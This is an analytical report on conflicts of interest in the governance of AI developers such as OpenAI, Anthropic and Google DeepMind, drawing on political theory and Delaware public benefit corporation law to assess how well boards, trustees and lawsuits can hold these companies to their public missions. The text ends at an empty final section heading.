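# Conflicts between commercial and public-interest roles in the governance of AI developers

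## Who holds two roles in AI development, and how a check is judged

Three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe their purpose in nearly the same words. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says in *Finding humour in AI* that its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has reworded its mission over the years (Fortune, 2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the charity that controls OpenAI, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that the mission is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, commits to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

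In November 2026 Anthropic announced the close of its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public, in a notice that ends with the company's mission (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. The price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Earlier that month OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google DeepMind sells no shares of its own because it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation.

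Training and running AI systems costs more each year, and the people who pay for it expect a return. The law professor Maroussia Lévesque argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that all three companies start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to purely corporate incentives, but that all three end up favouring money whenever it conflicts with their mission. The need for capital shows that the companies are under financial pressure, but whether they have given way to it has to be judged from the record of each decision.

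Governance here means the rules and bodies that determine who directs a company and who can overrule its directors. Much of AI governance depends on people and organisations that have both commercial and public-interest roles. Some directors own shares in the company whose public mission they are meant to protect. Outside testers need the company's permission to test, and governments buy the products they regulate.

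### Companies, charities and the people around them

A company raises money by selling shares, which normally carry a vote and a claim on the profits. It can give votes and profits to different people by creating several share classes with different voting and economic rights. (Anthropic sold Class A shares to the public and Class N shares to the seven technology companies.) Shareholders ordinarily elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.

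A charity has no shareholders, and its board must spend its money on a stated purpose, but it may own a business. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a structure in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those it affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

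Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin explains in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) that courts developed the duty for people who hold power over another person's property or affairs, because they can often use that power to benefit themselves. A court can make a disloyal fiduciary pay for the harm or can undo the contracts involved. Rodwin also warns that writers often use "fiduciary" metaphorically, for people who may not be legally bound by the duty. His warning is relevant to a sentence Lévesque quotes from OpenAI's charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity cannot sue, so someone else must have the power to enforce such a promise, and how well it is enforced depends largely on who that is.

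Founders usually keep shares in the company and often run it. Investors put in money for a return. Suppliers sell the chips and computing power, and several of them also invest. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, NVIDIA and TSMC, along with Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI products. Staff build the systems and commonly take part of their pay in shares. Directors answer for the company as a whole. At Anthropic, a separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of the directors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and they need the developer to give them access to anything beyond the public product. State agencies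 write and enforce rules, and some also buy AI or promote it as a national industry. The public uses the products, bears the risks and elects none of the directors. All three missions name it as the beneficiary.

### Two kinds of conflict

Most later writers on medicine adopted the definition that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). He described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. The primary interest is the purpose of the job. Secondary interests also include promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate within limits. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), Thompson adds that rules concentrate on money because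 it is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more than the others.

On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the money has swayed anyone. People accused of a conflict tend to hear an accusation of dishonesty and respond by defending their honesty. Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung call this reply the "honesty claim", according to the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, and they think it misses the point. Outsiders cannot see motives, an inquiry into them would be intrusive, and the decision-makers themselves do not always know why they decided as they did.

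A better reply is "judge my decision, not my finances". Thompson answers that many people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that experts may be able to assess it only after the damage is done. This closely describes decisions about whether an AI model is safe to release.

Others deny that the two interests ever conflict. In *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?*, Fung gives the example of Charles Wilson, who left General Motors, a defence contractor he ran, to head the US defence department in the 1950s. Wilson told senators he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa. OpenAI makes a similar claim when it writes that its new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The two may usually advance together, but controls are meant for the cases when they don't.

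Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, grades the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. It grades the possible harm by the value of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and how accountable the person is to others. A director with a large shareholding in a trillion-dollar AI developer scores high on nearly all of these. Accountability is the easiest factor to change through institutional design, but the National Academies add the condition that reviewers must have no conflicts of their own.

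A conflict of roles arises when one person or body owes duties to two parties whose interests can diverge. Rodwin's examples show how this differs from a conflict of interest. A doctor who sells the medicines he prescribes has a conflict of interest, because his income rises with each prescription. A lawyer who represents two clients with opposed interests has a conflict of roles, even if she works for nothing. Rodwin would object to the separate names, since the law has long called both conflicts of interest, and he criticises Thompson's definition for straying from legal usage. The National Academies do separate them. They call a clash between two duties a "conflict of obligation", in which nobody can say beforehand which duty comes first.

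The two kinds of conflict are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. The doctor can stop selling medicines, but the lawyer has no financial interest to give up and must drop a client. A director of a public benefit corporation has to weigh shareholders' interests against the public's, so she has the lawyer's conflict even if she owns no shares. If she does own shares, she also has the doctor's conflict, and selling the shares removes only that one.

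Rodwin also points out that a conflict of interest exists only when someone has an obligation that conflicting interests threaten; the interests alone are not enough. A chip company that wants to sell more chips has no conflict of interest, but its executive would have one if they joined a board that must decide how many chips to buy.

### The usual remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, which may be why it is the most popular. It helps only people who can act on it, and patients, students and citizens often have no alternative. It can also backfire. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* cites work by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict felt free to give more biased advice because they had warned their clients. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that clients can feel pressure to satisfy an adviser's interest once the adviser has disclosed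 it.

Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. In 2002 New York City's Conflicts of Interest Board advised the mayor, Michael Bloomberg, to recuse himself from all matters relating to his company, Bloomberg L.P. Recusal works when the conflict affects a small part of the job, but the head of an AI company cannot step aside from decisions about AI. Strict recusal rules also exclude people with useful expertise. Fung and Thompson describe an educational economist whom the rules kept away from federal student loan policy because she still had a student loan, as tens of millions of Americans do.

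To divest, a person sells the interest or puts it in a blind trust, where they know the total value but not what the trust holds. Fung thinks this is very workable for someone like the median US senator, whose wealth was $1.75 million in 2018, but much harder for multibillionaires with holdings across the whole economy. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell because they have no open market, as was the case for Anthropic's shares until 19 November 2026.

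The most thorough remedy is to separate the two roles between different people or bodies, but this can waste knowledge. Thompson notes that the scientist who discovered and patented a treatment may be the only person able to design a valid trial of it. The law sometimes allows combined roles for a similar reason. It lets some firms both trade securities for themselves and act as brokers for clients, because a useful market would otherwise disappear. Rodwin explains that the law generally requires the fiduciary to disclose the conflict in full and the person whose interests are at stake to consent. A client who refuses can find another lawyer, but the public has no comparable way to refuse an AI developer. The consent condition is therefore not met for the public mission, and some other body has to be able to refuse on the public's behalf.

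### Why a check needs power and a motive

James Madison worked out what such a body needs in two newspaper essays defending the proposed US constitution. In *The Federalist 10*, of November 1787, he started from a legal rule, "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". Interest, he wrote, would certainly bias the man's judgement and might well corrupt his integrity. Thompson drew the same distinction between certain bias and possible corruption two centuries later. Madison thought the rule applied even more strongly to groups. When a legislature votes on private debts, creditors and debtors judge their own case, and the stronger side will probably win.

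Madison rejected the idea that wise leaders would balance rival interests fairly, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He concluded that a constitution has to control the effects of rival interests, since nobody can abolish the interests themselves. The same objection applies to anyone who relies on the founders' good character to protect a company's public mission.

The method comes from *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. Each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. They also should not depend on the other branches for their pay, or their independence would be "merely nominal". Madison allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, because their special qualifications matter most and their permanent tenure soon ends any dependence on whoever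 chose them. Above all, the people in each branch need both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others.

Madison said that the policy of having rival interests restrain each other could be traced through private affairs as well as public ones. It fits companies imperfectly, because the investors, the executives and much of the staff may all gain from the same rise in the share price, so the rival interests may be missing.

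Madison's approach is also in tension with Thompson's. The usual remedies remove private interest from a decision, while Madison wanted to use it. A trustee with no shares has no financial reason to favour investors or to oppose them, so the motive to oppose them has to come from something else, such as reputation, conviction or pride in the office. Madison was also wary of self-appointed authority, which he called "at best" a "precarious security" because a power independent of society might take the wrong side. (At Anthropic the existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with the company, according to the Future of Life Institute.) And he doubted that an absolute veto was enough, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

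Five questions follow for any body that is meant to check an AI developer.

1. Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? Removal matters as much as appointment. Fung notes that in February 2025 President Trump dismissed the director of the US Office of Government Ethics, whom the Senate had confirmed two months before.
2. Who pays it? This covers fees, grants and shares, and also the hope of being hired again.
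3. What can it see? A reviewer who sees only what the company selects is reviewing the selection.
4. What can it stop? These are Madison's legal means: a veto, a vote, the power to dismiss an executive or to go to court.
5. May it publish what it finds without the company's consent? Madison held that dependence on the people was the primary control on government, and people cannot react to what they never learn.

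There is no separate question about motive because outsiders cannot observe it; appointment and pay are the nearest visible evidence. The answers also cannot simply be added up. A veto is of little use to a board that learns of a decision afterwards. An evaluator with no power to stop anything can still matter a great deal if it has full access and may publish, provided that someone who does have that power reads its findings.

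## How private interests are presented as the public interest

An evaluator's published findings help only if readers can tell whether a company is arguing for the public's interest or its own. This is often hard, because anyone who stands to gain from something has a reason to claim that everyone will gain. Political theorists studied this habit long before AI companies existed, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

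### Property owners who spoke as human beings

The best-known account is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). He uses "public sphere" to mean the open discussion in which private people meet as a public and judge those who hold power. In his history, it grew out of the reading public of eighteenth-century Europe, which discussed literature first and politics later.

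A man who took part had two roles. He discussed books as one human being among others, talking about love, freedom and his own experience, but he discussed politics as an owner of goods, talking about how the state should regulate trade and property. Law and custom kept women and dependants out of the political discussions, while women readers, apprentices and servants often took a more active part in the literary ones than the owners did.

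Educated people nevertheless thought of both as a single public, so when owners wanted to influence the government in their shared interests as owners, they could speak with the authority of human beings in general. Habermas calls this the "fictitious identity" of the roles of owner and human being, and he thinks the developed public sphere was based on it.

People accepted the fiction partly because the same men usually had both property and education. It was also useful for a time, because the public's opponents were absolute rulers and their controls on trade, and owners' interest in freedom from arbitrary government overlapped with everyone else's. When John Locke wrote of "the preservation of property", he meant life and liberty as well as land.

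The owners still had to explain why most people had no say, since by their own principle a public that excluded whole groups was not a public. They answered that a property test permanently excluded nobody, because anyone with ability and luck could acquire property and the education that came with it. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* traces this answer to three assumptions of classical economics: that competition was free, that ownership was spread widely among small producers whose goods exchanged for the value of the labour in them, and that supply and demand balanced, so that no willing worker stayed idle. Habermas says that reality did not meet these conditions even in the early nineteenth century, but came close enough to make the claim credible.

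He concludes that the public's view of itself was "ideology and simultaneously more than mere ideology". It was ideology because the interest of one class was taken for the interest of everyone. It was more than that because the owners had committed themselves to the principle that laws should rest on reasons anyone could examine, and the people they excluded could hold them to that principle.

In the 1840s, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued that a class seeking to replace the ruling class has to present its own interest as the common interest of society. In their view, the claim is partly true at first, because the rising class has not yet had the chance to develop separate interests, but it becomes less true once that class has won. If they were right, such a claim needs rechecking whenever the speaker's position changes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research charity with no shareholders,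 and investors and employees now own most of its business. A statement about benefiting humanity that may have been accurate for the charity could be misleading for the company.

### When business addresses the citizen

Later in the book, Habermas describes how companies turned this way of speaking into a professional technique. Companies address people as consumers in ordinary advertising, which openly tries to sell them something, and as citizens in public relations. The sender of a public relations message hides his business intentions "in the role of someone interested in the public welfare". Habermas traces public relations to Ivy Lee, who developed publicity methods to defend American big business, especially Standard Oil and the Pennsylvania Railroad, against attacks by social reformers.

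A company that uses publicity to present its interests as the public interest gains sales and also what Habermas calls "quasi-political credit", the kind of respect people usually show to public authority. The practice also weakens the public's ability to judge. Eighteenth-century property owners at least had to argue with people who could answer back, whereas a publicity office arranges events, supplies the press with finished material and hopes for general goodwill. If people then agree that the company serves the public, their agreement is poor evidence that it does, because nobody has tested the claim in argument.

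Much of Habermas's evidence comes from what publicity professionals wrote about their own work, including a textbook that recommends twenty ways of making news. These writings show what the professionals intended, but they are weak evidence of how far they succeeded. Habermas was also writing about established firms defending their existing business. Some AI developers, by contrast, wrote a public purpose into their founding documents before they had a product to sell, and it would be unfair to assume that their founders were hiding anything. But a sincere mission earns a company the same quasi-political credit as an insincere one, and the company can keep using that credit after its interests have changed.

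### Whom the word "humanity" leaves out

In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), Nancy Fraser wants to keep the idea of a public sphere but thinks Habermas idealised the historical one. She relies on historians who looked for the people missing from his account. Joan Landes found that French republicans developed their "manly" style of public speech in deliberate opposition to the salons, where women had more of a place. Geoff Eley found that middle-class men used the clubs and societies of the period to prepare to govern. Mary Ryan found that nineteenth-century American women, shut out of official politics, entered public life through reform societies, street protests and campaigns for women's rights. The group that called itself the public was one of several publics, and it worked to exclude the others.

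Most of the formal exclusions have since ended. Fraser's more lasting objection is to the rule that people in a public discussion should set aside differences of rank and wealth and talk as if they were equals, even though the differences remain. She cites research on mixed-sex meetings in which men interrupted women more than women interrupted men, and spoke more often and for longer. Agreeing to ignore such differences usually helps whoever already has the advantage, and private ownership of the media gives those people better means of being heard.

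She also objects to limiting discussion to the common good, because nobody can know beforehand whether a discussion will uncover a shared interest or a real conflict. Drawing on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, she argues that if speakers may not mention their own interests, the weaker ones may never discover that the "we" does not include them. "All of humanity" is a "we" broad enough to include both an illustrator who has lost her commissions to an image generator and a shareholder in the company that built it. A statement that AI benefits humanity does not identify who gains and who loses.

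Labels can also keep an issue out of public debate. Fraser's example is workplace democracy, which disappears from general debate once people call it a "managerial" problem and leave it to specialists. Decisions about when to release an AI model are at least as easy to label "technical".

Fraser then distinguishes weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics, such as sovereign parliaments, which also make decisions. Journalists, academic critics and users of AI products are weak publics in this sense, and so is a consultation whose results a company may ignore. They affect a company's decisions mainly when someone with a vote, a veto or a court order takes up their case, or when the company loses customers or staff because of them. Fraser admits that she does not know how strong publics should be accountable to the people outside them.

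Later theorists have largely accepted Fraser's corrections. Mansbridge's chapter in *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* lists four of her ideas that are now established in the theory of deliberative democracy. One is that self-interest has a place in public argument, as long as fairness and other people's rights constrain it. On this view, a company does better to say what it stands to gain and argue from there than to present itself as having nothing at stake.

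### How an insincere argument can bind the speaker

The political theorist Jon Elster agrees that appeals to the common good are often insincere, but he thinks they still limit what the speaker can get. Elster's *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of an essay on strategic uses of argument, compares the convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787 with the French constituent assembly of 1789–91. He asks why self-interested delegates would make impartial arguments when they could bargain or call a vote. Some want to win over colleagues who have no stake in the matter, some want to make a private deal harder to detect, and others fear disapproval. All of these reasons depend on at least a few people sincerely caring about impartiality, since otherwise impartial arguments would impress no one.

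Elster, in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), names two constraints on such speakers. One is the imperfection constraint, which is that a justification works against the speaker if it is too blatantly self-serving. Suppose the rich propose a tax cut for all the rich and only the rich, arguing that everyone will eventually benefit. The argument is impartial in form, but it suits them so well that listeners become suspicious. The rich would do better to argue for a cut that covers some of the rich and some poorer people too. A cut for the poor alone might win easily, but the rich would get nothing from it. To make their case plausible, the rich have to give up some of what they want, which is a real concession to other people.

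The speaker also has to be consistent. If he justifies one decision by a principle and then abandons the principle as soon as it becomes inconvenient, he will look like an opportunist, so he may have to accept some results he dislikes.

Elster calls the overall effect the "civilising force of hypocrisy". Because the powerful have to give reasons, they cannot use all of their bargaining power, and the results tend to be fairer. He contrasts this with the southern delegates of 1787, who met behind closed doors and threatened to leave the union, hardly trying to defend slavery as moral. He thinks they might have had to be more restrained in public.

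Elster's own examples also show that the constraints can be weak. In the 1920s Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which looked neutral but reduced admissions from New York. The policy served its purpose imperfectly, as the theory predicts, since a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee might have gained by it, but the discrimination continued. Elster describes his claims about fairness as speculative. He also concedes that a speaker who only wants to persuade neutral listeners can use inconsistent arguments, because consistency is necessary only for deceiving them about his motives.

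Both constraints depend on speakers facing consequences when they are seen to be self-serving or inconsistent. Someone has to remember what the speaker said before and be able to penalize a change of position.

### Two commitments that changed

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax form that the government publishes. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, compared OpenAI's forms and reported the result in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. The form for 2022 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, did not include the word "safely" or the clause about financial return. It used OpenAI's current wording, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all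 of humanity".

Ebrahim overstates the evidence when he reads the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter already used the shorter wording, so the company may have been bringing the form into line with it. As Ebrahim acknowledges, OpenAI still says on its website that the mission requires it to advance safety, and its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware contains several safety conditions. His narrower point, that it is harder to hold a board to account for safety when its mission does not mention the word, is more convincing.

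The clause about money is more revealing. Late in 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit structure. OpenAI could then hardly go on calling itself unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. Elster's consistency constraint applied because OpenAI's words no longer matched its conduct, but OpenAI restored the match by changing the words. It could do so with little consequence because few people read tax forms, and Ebrahim says that the deletion of "safely" went largely unreported.

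The new wording of the mission also does worse on imperfection, because it fits the company's commercial interest very closely. Almost any successful product can count as a benefit to humanity. In the old clause, the company promised something investors would not have asked for, which gave outsiders a reason to take the promise seriously.

Critics often call this "ethics washing", meaning that a company advertises principles to improve its reputation or head off regulation while carrying on as before. The charge fits the tax forms only loosely, because OpenAI could have kept the old clause if it had been only for show.

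Anthropic's commitment to pause was much more specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability in AI models with the safety measures each level would require. The company committed to pausing development of stronger models, or delaying their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to carry out the measures. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, and its example was a rogue state, not a business rival. In an October 2024 revision, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

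In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its general promise to pause on its own. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a narrower commitment to hold back when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research.

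The 2023 promise did well on the imperfection constraint. It could have cost Anthropic a great deal of money, which made it credible. The 2026 reasoning implies that Anthropic should usually keep building, which is also what its investors would want. This argument is convenient for Anthropic but could still be correct, and a pause by Anthropic alone might well achieve nothing. But outsiders have lost a piece of evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company that cared only about revenue would now make the same argument.

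Elster's consistency constraint slowed Anthropic's retreat from its promise and made the retreat visible, but did not prevent it. Anthropic published and explained each change, accepting some embarrassment and allowing critics to quote the old text against the new, but it faced almost no other consequences. The promise was part of a voluntary policy that the company could amend, and no outside body had the power to hold it to the original version.

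### The argument for staying at the frontier

Both changes rest on an argument that developers often make. They say very powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company takes part, because several companies and governments have the money and the will to build it. Some of its dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers without access to those models will miss them. The models cost billions of dollars to build and run, and only customers and investors will pay that much. A company at the frontier can show that safeguards are compatible with a good product, and customers and lawmakers can then demand the same from its rivals. If the careful companies withdraw, their staff, customers and influence go to the others. By this reasoning, revenue is a means to the mission, and a careful company that gave it up would be failing the public.

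Most of the argument's premises are factual claims that could be true, and none of it is absurd. Motives are hard to judge here because a sincere believer in the argument and a person who only wants to get rich would usually do the same things, such as raise capital, release good models and try to stay ahead. Observers can distinguish the two only when their goals require different actions.

Elster's work on threats and warnings helps explain one doubt about the premise that AI is coming anyway. A threat concerns what the speaker will do, while a warning concerns what will happen regardless. A union leader who says he will be unable to stop his members from striking has phrased a threat as a warning, and the employer may suspect that he has more control than he admits. A leading developer's warning that the race will go on without it may raise the same suspicion, because the developer is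 among the fastest in that race. *Alchemies of the Mind* also mentions warnings that make themselves true. In 1789 the politician Mirabeau publicly told the French king that the royal troops were unreliable, which may have made them so. Companies that keep telling investors and governments that nobody can stop the race may likewise be helping to make it unstoppable.

An AI company's claim that it reduces danger by building frontier models would be weaker if rivals brought their own releases forward each time it launched one, because its presence would then be adding to the danger. The case for needing access to such models would weaken if the most useful safety research came from people without them, or if the company kept its own findings to itself. The claim would also suffer if rivals failed to copy the company's safeguards, or followed it in weakening them. A company that says it cannot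 stop alone should welcome a rule that would stop everyone, so lobbying against such rules would be hard to explain.

The most direct evidence is what the company does when safety is expensive. Delaying a launch or refusing a contract, at a serious cost and for a stated reason, would support the argument for staying at the frontier, while a run of close decisions that all went the commercial way would count against it. The argument also needs a limit, because if it justifies staying at the frontier at any level of risk, no evidence about risk could count against it. Anthropic's original commitment to pause set a fairly clear limit, but its narrower 2026 commitment applies only while the company believes it is well ahead.

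### Are warnings of extinction a sales pitch?

Developers also warn that AI could end in disaster. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) use Habermas's later work to argue that these warnings serve the companies. They criticize the claim that machines more intelligent than humans are possible or even inevitable, and that such machines could cause human extinction if nobody controls them. In Habermas's account, a speaker who seeks honest understanding claims that the statement is true, that the speaker means it, and that it is right by the norms that apply. A listener may challenge any of these claims. A speaker who fails on any of them may be acting strategically, trying to influence people by something other than the better argument.

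On truth, the paper rejects the idea that intelligence arises from matter in a way that engineers could reproduce. It argues that thinking belongs to a whole living person among other people, and should not be attributed to a brain, let alone to a program that calculates which words are likely to occur together. On sincerity, the paper points to who benefits. Sam Altman warned of extinction while running a company whose mission is to build the technology. Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause while apparently investing in his own AI company. The paper suggests that a technology attracts more money the more powerful it sounds, and that companies that supply both the hopes and the fears control the whole discussion.

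The paper's argument about truth is its weakest part. A system that plans well, writes software and pursues a goal could do great damage even if it were not conscious and understood nothing in the human sense. AI systems have become far more capable since the paper appeared, and that progress did not require philosophers to agree on what intelligence is.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not show that the claim is false or insincere. Westerstrand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what speakers believe, that they worked from selected examples, and that some people who warn of extinction probably mean it. They also note that scholars discussed the danger for some time before business leaders took it up, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are marketing. Elster's imperfection constraint doesn't settle whether a speaker is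 sincere. An executive who says that his own product might be dangerous is speaking against his interest, but he could be doing so out of honesty or as a skilled way to persuade. Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest avoids this difficulty because it depends only on whether the executive has something to gain.

The paper is more persuasive about who gets to define the problem. In September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations that an "expert consensus" supported the warnings of extinction, although many experts disagreed. The same month the government closed its independent advisory board on AI ethics without a public announcement. It had also set up a frontier AI task force, led by a technology investor, that recruited researchers with experience at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among other places. Shortly before Britain hosted an AI summit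 that November, 122 organisations complained in an open letter that industry voices dominated the event and that the concerns of the people the signatories represented had been neglected. Fraser would call the signatories a weak public, because they could publish their objection but had no vote on the agenda.

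## What company law requires of directors with a public mission

Company law largely determines who has a vote, and critics without one depend on those who do. It also sets out what directors must aim for and who can sue them. American companies choose the state whose law governs their internal affairs, and most large ones choose Delaware. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), while Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation.

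### How far an ordinary board can go

On the usual reading of Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary corporation must serve its shareholders, and may look after customers, staff or the public only as a way of making shareholders richer in the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave this limit as a reason for choosing unusual legal forms. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, thinks their concern is overstated.

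Weiss points out that dangerous products are often bad for business. They bring lawsuits, bad publicity and attention from regulators, so a board can usually present a safety measure as an investment. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, unless the directors acted in bad faith or the decision was irrational. Some scholars conclude that nobody can enforce the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth unless directors admit to ignoring it.

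Directors occasionally admit that they are putting a public mission ahead of shareholders' returns. The two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, tried to stop eBay from increasing its stake because they wanted to protect the site's community spirit. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware judge cancelled their takeover defence, ruling that a for-profit corporation was the wrong vehicle for purely philanthropic aims.

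An ordinary board has least freedom when it sells the company for cash. The old shareholders will have no part in the company's future, so the directors cannot justify a lower price by pointing to later benefits. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have considered other factors as well as the price.

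### A duty to balance

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and last revised the main rules for it in 2020. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. A benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Economic and technological effects count, so almost any useful product could qualify. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, shows that the company named its mission statement as its benefit. A judge would have little basis for deciding whether releasing a particular model served "the long-term benefit of humanity".

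Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people affected and the named benefit, but it does not weight or rank them. This is what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, and the statute leaves directors to resolve it.

The law also protects nearly any decision directors make. They satisfy their duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a condition met if even one sensible person would approve. A board that released a profitable model early and a board that held the same model back at great cost could both meet this test.

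Section 365 also provides that owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with a large shareholding can therefore still count as "disinterested". Thompson's definition has no such exception. Delaware's lawmakers had a practical reason to include one, since founders and investors often sit on boards, and many boards would otherwise be left without protection. But the exception allows a court to treat a director as neutral between the public and the shareholders when she is one of the shareholders.

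The section also limits the consequences of failing to balance the three interests. Delaware companies may use their charters to free directors from paying damages for most mistakes, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a PBC director's failure to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. A successful plaintiff could therefore usually get, at most, a court order against the company's decision.

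Section 366 also requires the company to give shareholders a statement, at least every two years, of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so the directors judge their own performance by criteria they set. The law does not require an outside audit or publication, although a company may commit itself to both in its charter or bylaws. In practice, a statement sent to the shareholders of a large listed company will soon be public.

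### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

The difference between 2% and $2 million is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys 24,097 shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports a total of 13,086,672,593 shares, based on a filing made before Anthropic enlarged the offering. Two per cent of that total is about 262 million shares, which would have cost roughly $21.7 billion, nearly 11,000 times as much. The enlarged offering raises the 2% figure slightly and leaves the $2 million figure unchanged.

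Before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, only the 2% rule applied. Anthropic reported that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, so a plaintiff then needed about $19 billion in shares. Now 241 people with 100 shares each could bring a case together. A public listing puts a company under more pressure to make money, but it also makes the mission easier to enforce in one way. OpenAI remains private, so the 2% rule still applies. At its reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a plaintiff would need about $25 billion in shares, and only the OpenAI Foundation and a handful of very large investors could hold enough shares to sue alone.

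Besides meeting the threshold, a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so campaigners cannot wait for a reckless release and then buy shares to sue over it. They must also usually ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be futile. A shareholder who thinks the board spends too much on safety could also sue under the same section, because shareholders' financial interests are among those the board must balance.

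The public has no claim at all. Section 365 provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Suppose that criminals use an AI model to shut down a town's hospital. The town might be able to sue the developer for the damage under other laws, but it could not sue the directors for giving its safety too little weight. OpenAI's charter speaks of a fiduciary duty to humanity, and PBC law expressly creates no such duty. (OpenAI's controlling charity is under separate rules, which state attorneys general enforce.)

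According to Weiss, there are no reported Delaware lawsuits to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission. The obstacles to suing are enough to explain this, though directors may also have behaved well. Investors in private startups rarely sue even over their own money, because founders avoid investors known for suing.

### Will directors use their freedom?

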